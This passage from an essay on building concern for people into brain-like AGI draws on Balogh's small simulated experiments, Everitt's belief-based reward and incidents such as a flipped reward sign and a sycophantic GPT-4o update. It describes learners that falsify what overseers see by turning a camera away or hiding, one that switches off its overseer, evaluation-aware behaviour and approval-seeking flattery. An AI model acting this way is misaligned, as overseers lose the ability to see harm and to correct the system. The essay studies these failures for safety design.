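Once the camera faces the wall, the machine also has a reason to leave it there, because it would lose 80 points by looking back. People sometimes avoid looking too, as Ben would if he left Zoe's message unread.

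Rewarding the machine only for reducing a patient's pain would be worse, though a designer might do so to avoid penalizing it for pain the patient arrived with. The machine could gain 80 points by calming the patient, upset him without losing any, and gain 80 more by calming him again.

One remedy for the turned camera is to keep the last reading until the machine sees the man again and he is better. Looking away would then bring no reward. Balogh tested a version of this idea by giving learners a new action, hiding, which brought as much reward as the best version of their own task. Hiding left the thirsty person waiting and falsified what the overseer saw. A learner that had built its idea of acceptable behaviour from reports hid at nearly every step, with somebody waiting about half the time. The reported harm was 0.000 per step, but the real harm was 0.264, about 22 times the 0.012 that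 even a perfect helper couldn't avoid. A second learner judged actions by what happened to the thirsty person, and counted a request that vanished without a drink as a missed request. It classed hiding as harmful from the first example it saw, though nobody had forbidden it, and its real harm stayed at 0.012.

This is the closest to a direct test of the failure in the table, and the result is encouraging. But it is one researcher's experiment in a very small simulated world, where the second learner could read each person's true state. A hospital's machine can't do that with pain and has to depend on some kind of report. Balogh also notes that his method wouldn't catch a learner that could fake the relief, which is what the sedative does. In that case he would rely on the recipient's thanks. This would catch the sedative, because a heavily sedated man can't thank anyone, but it would pass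 a treatment that left him in pain if he gave thanks out of politeness.

Tom Everitt and colleagues have proposed defining the reward on what the system believes about the world, so that changing what it sees does not by itself change the reward. With its camera to the wall, the machine would still believe that the man's shoulder was out of its socket, and would still lose reward by leaving him. For a brain-like AGI, this brings back the symbol grounding problem, because the designers would need a way to find "he is in pain" among its learned concepts and keep track of it as the system kept learning. Byrnes's circuit is one proposed way to do this, but nobody has tried it in a machine.

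Even a perfect reading of present distress would miss harm that hasn't happened yet. In one of Balogh's situations, somebody asks for water, the only water is poisoned and there are two steps left. If the learner spends a step on its own task, nobody is hurt at that moment, but too little time is left to replace the water and then serve it. Balogh compared safeguards from 162 starting situations. With a safeguard that checked only for immediate harm, 18 people went thirsty needlessly. With one that accounted for later harm, none did.

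### Concern for the wrong things

Goslings will follow the first conspicuous thing they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. This is nearly always their mother, but people have made them follow boots and boxes. Byrnes explains this with a crude innate detector that accepts anything roughly mother-like. During those few hours, the detector trains a predictor on whatever is in view, and then the training stops permanently. A machine with a crude detector for people could also fix on the wrong things. It might comfort a doll that plays a recorded cry and ignore a silent child sitting nearby.

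Designers could control what the machine encounters while the detector is teaching the predictor, which is easier with a machine than with a gosling. They could also keep correcting the predictor with human-labelled examples. Ordinary image classifiers improve with this kind of correction, but no one has tested it on a learner whose concern depends on the classifier. Concern for animals is harder to handle because it may not be a mistake. LeCun regards human fondness for helpless creatures of other species as a side effect of parental instincts. Most people would want a machine to mind when a dog is in pain, but few would want it to give the dog the last box of food, so the designers would have to decide how much a dog's distress should count.

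When people hide their pain, the machine would have to judge by the situation and by what it had learned from medical records, which might make it overconfident. Someone born unable to feel pain may have a terrible-looking injury and want only a bandage and a lift home, and the machine would have to be able to accept that.

The circuit's friend-or-enemy setting is a worse danger because it could make the machine spiteful. One remedy is to fix the setting at "friend". Yoshida and Man in effect did this by giving the partner's need a positive weight that the agent could not change, which ruled out spite. However, their agents never met anyone who behaved badly. If a man were stealing from his elderly mother, a machine that counted everyone as a friend would feel sorry for both of them, but it is unclear what it would do.

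A fixed sign can also flip by accident. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model on people's ratings of its text when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had been giving very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like the cord any worker can pull to stop a Toyota production line would have let a rater halt the run. That precaution is sensible for a model that only writes text, but in a system that acts in the world and is rewarded for other people's welfare, a reversed sign would reward it for making everyone worse off.

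A machine might also learn to want people's approval instead of their well-being. Byrnes notices the wish for approval in himself. He would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for his career. So the wish isn't simply a strategy for getting help, and it gives some people's opinions more weight than others'. A machine with the same wish might work hardest for the patients it admired.

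Something like this has already happened with chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Withdrawing the update worked, which is some evidence that reducing the weight on approval helps. Byrnes thinks the pride that keeps people to their principles comes from the same reward, so removing approval altogether might do more harm in a brain-like AGI.

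Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, distinguishes care from catering, an easy substitute that gives people what they ask for at the moment. A good carer sometimes does the opposite, as when a physiotherapist makes a patient climb the stairs. Rousse worries that machines that cater to everyone will leave people unable to care about much themselves, and takes up Stuart Russell's picture of humanity as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". A reward for contented faces would push a machine toward catering. Rousse suggests asking whether a system leaves people more able to work out what matters to them, keep their promises and recover from mistakes together. These are good questions for a person to ask about a machine, but nobody has turned them into a reward.

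### When another reward is larger

The machine's other rewards can also outweigh a correct signal for other people's welfare. In Balogh's world, serving a thirsty person earns 3 points in thanks. If the learner loses 10 points for ignoring someone, it ignores them whenever its own task earns more than 13. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 1,003. A designer who knew the limits of the other rewards could choose a penalty that was always big enough. If every other reward stayed between −100 and 100 points, any penalty above 200 would do. But if a food bank doubled its bonus for fast deliveries every year, the bonus would eventually exceed any fixed penalty.

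Balogh's alternative is a veto. The learner first rules out every action that scores below 0.5 for acceptability. If they all score below 0.5, it keeps only the least bad one. It then chooses among the remaining actions by its own reward, so no bonus can make it take an action it has ruled out. People treat some duties this way. A nurse, for example, doesn't weigh a patient's life against her lunch break.

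His main test put a trained learner in a setting with poisoned water and new people who asked for help in new ways. The learner poisoned no one in any of the five runs while the veto was on. Without the veto, it was still poisoning people in three of the five at the end of the first phase, because habits from training had survived even though it scored those actions correctly. This is a difficulty for a plan to write concern into the reward function alone, since good values without a veto didn't reliably produce good behaviour in this world.

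The veto protects a wrong set of scores as well as a right one, and Balogh's guarantees assume that the learner can't tamper with the veto or with the rule that updates the scores. In a separate experiment, he let the learner switch off its overseer, which he calls its mother. Keeping her on was worthwhile only if the reward for being thanked for helping was at least 82 per cent of the reward for the learner's own task. When the rewards were 3 for thanks and 6 for the task, and the overseer ended the learner's turn whenever it tried something harmful, the learner often switched her off in all five runs. It had been given no concern for her, whereas Hinton's comparison suggests that a child who loved its mother would never do such a thing.

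### How to tell whether it worked

A test of concern has to measure how people actually fare, using something the machine can't affect. For the man with the shoulder, that could be an X-ray ordered by a doctor the machine never deals with. The testers would compare it with the machine's own distress readings, and a growing gap between the two would be a warning even if every patient looked calm. They would also need to give the machine chances to hide things and to gain from neglecting someone. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether it behaved well out of concern or because it had nothing to gain from neglect.

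Balogh's experiments are a useful model because he looked for where learned concern failed. A learner that identified two people by name failed a newcomer in a quarter to a third of cases. Learners that processed every person in the same way served worlds of eight and twelve people at once. He then had two people ask for water at the same time. The learner's description of its situation had room for only one request, so with two steps left it rated a step on its own task as harmless. That would have been correct with one person waiting, but with two it meant one would go thirsty. Limited water caused a similar failure because the learner didn't track how much was left and could waste the last dose on somebody who hadn't asked.

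Concern can also break down later, when the machine learns something else. Balogh gave his networks an extra task that pushed harmless and harmful remarks closer together in their internal representation. He protected some networks by accepting a change only if the network could still make every required judgement afterwards. The protected networks continued to speak without making harmful remarks. Of three unprotected networks, two ended up forbidding every action in some situations, and so gave no answer, while the third allowed harmful remarks. A tester would therefore need to repeat the whole examination after any substantial new training.

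The hardest part of the test is suffering unlike any in training. An AGI that had read medical books would already know about nearly every kind, but the testers could leave one kind out of everything that earned it reward. Suppose no patient in training had tinnitus, a constant ringing in the ears that doesn't show on the face and need not change the pulse. A woman then tells the AGI in a flat voice that the noise hasn't stopped for three weeks. The testers would first question the AGI to check that it understood how miserable this can be. They would then see whether it gave up anything to help her, compared with an otherwise identical AGI trained without the reward for concern. If it explained tinnitus well but went back to its deliveries without helping her, its concern would have covered only the kinds of distress it was trained on.

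Nobody can run this test on a brain-like AGI yet, but researchers could begin with simpler agents. One reader of Byrnes's series suggested building many simulated agents with slightly different innate drives to see how widely their behaviour varied. Designers might then learn which settings they have to get exactly right. Byrnes himself doubts that trials in a closed environment would be enough, even with tools for inspecting what the system has learned. The system may know it is in a trial, and IBTimes UK mentions research suggesting that some AI systems already behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. Testers would therefore also need to know how the machine treats the woman with tinnitus when it thinks nobody is checking.
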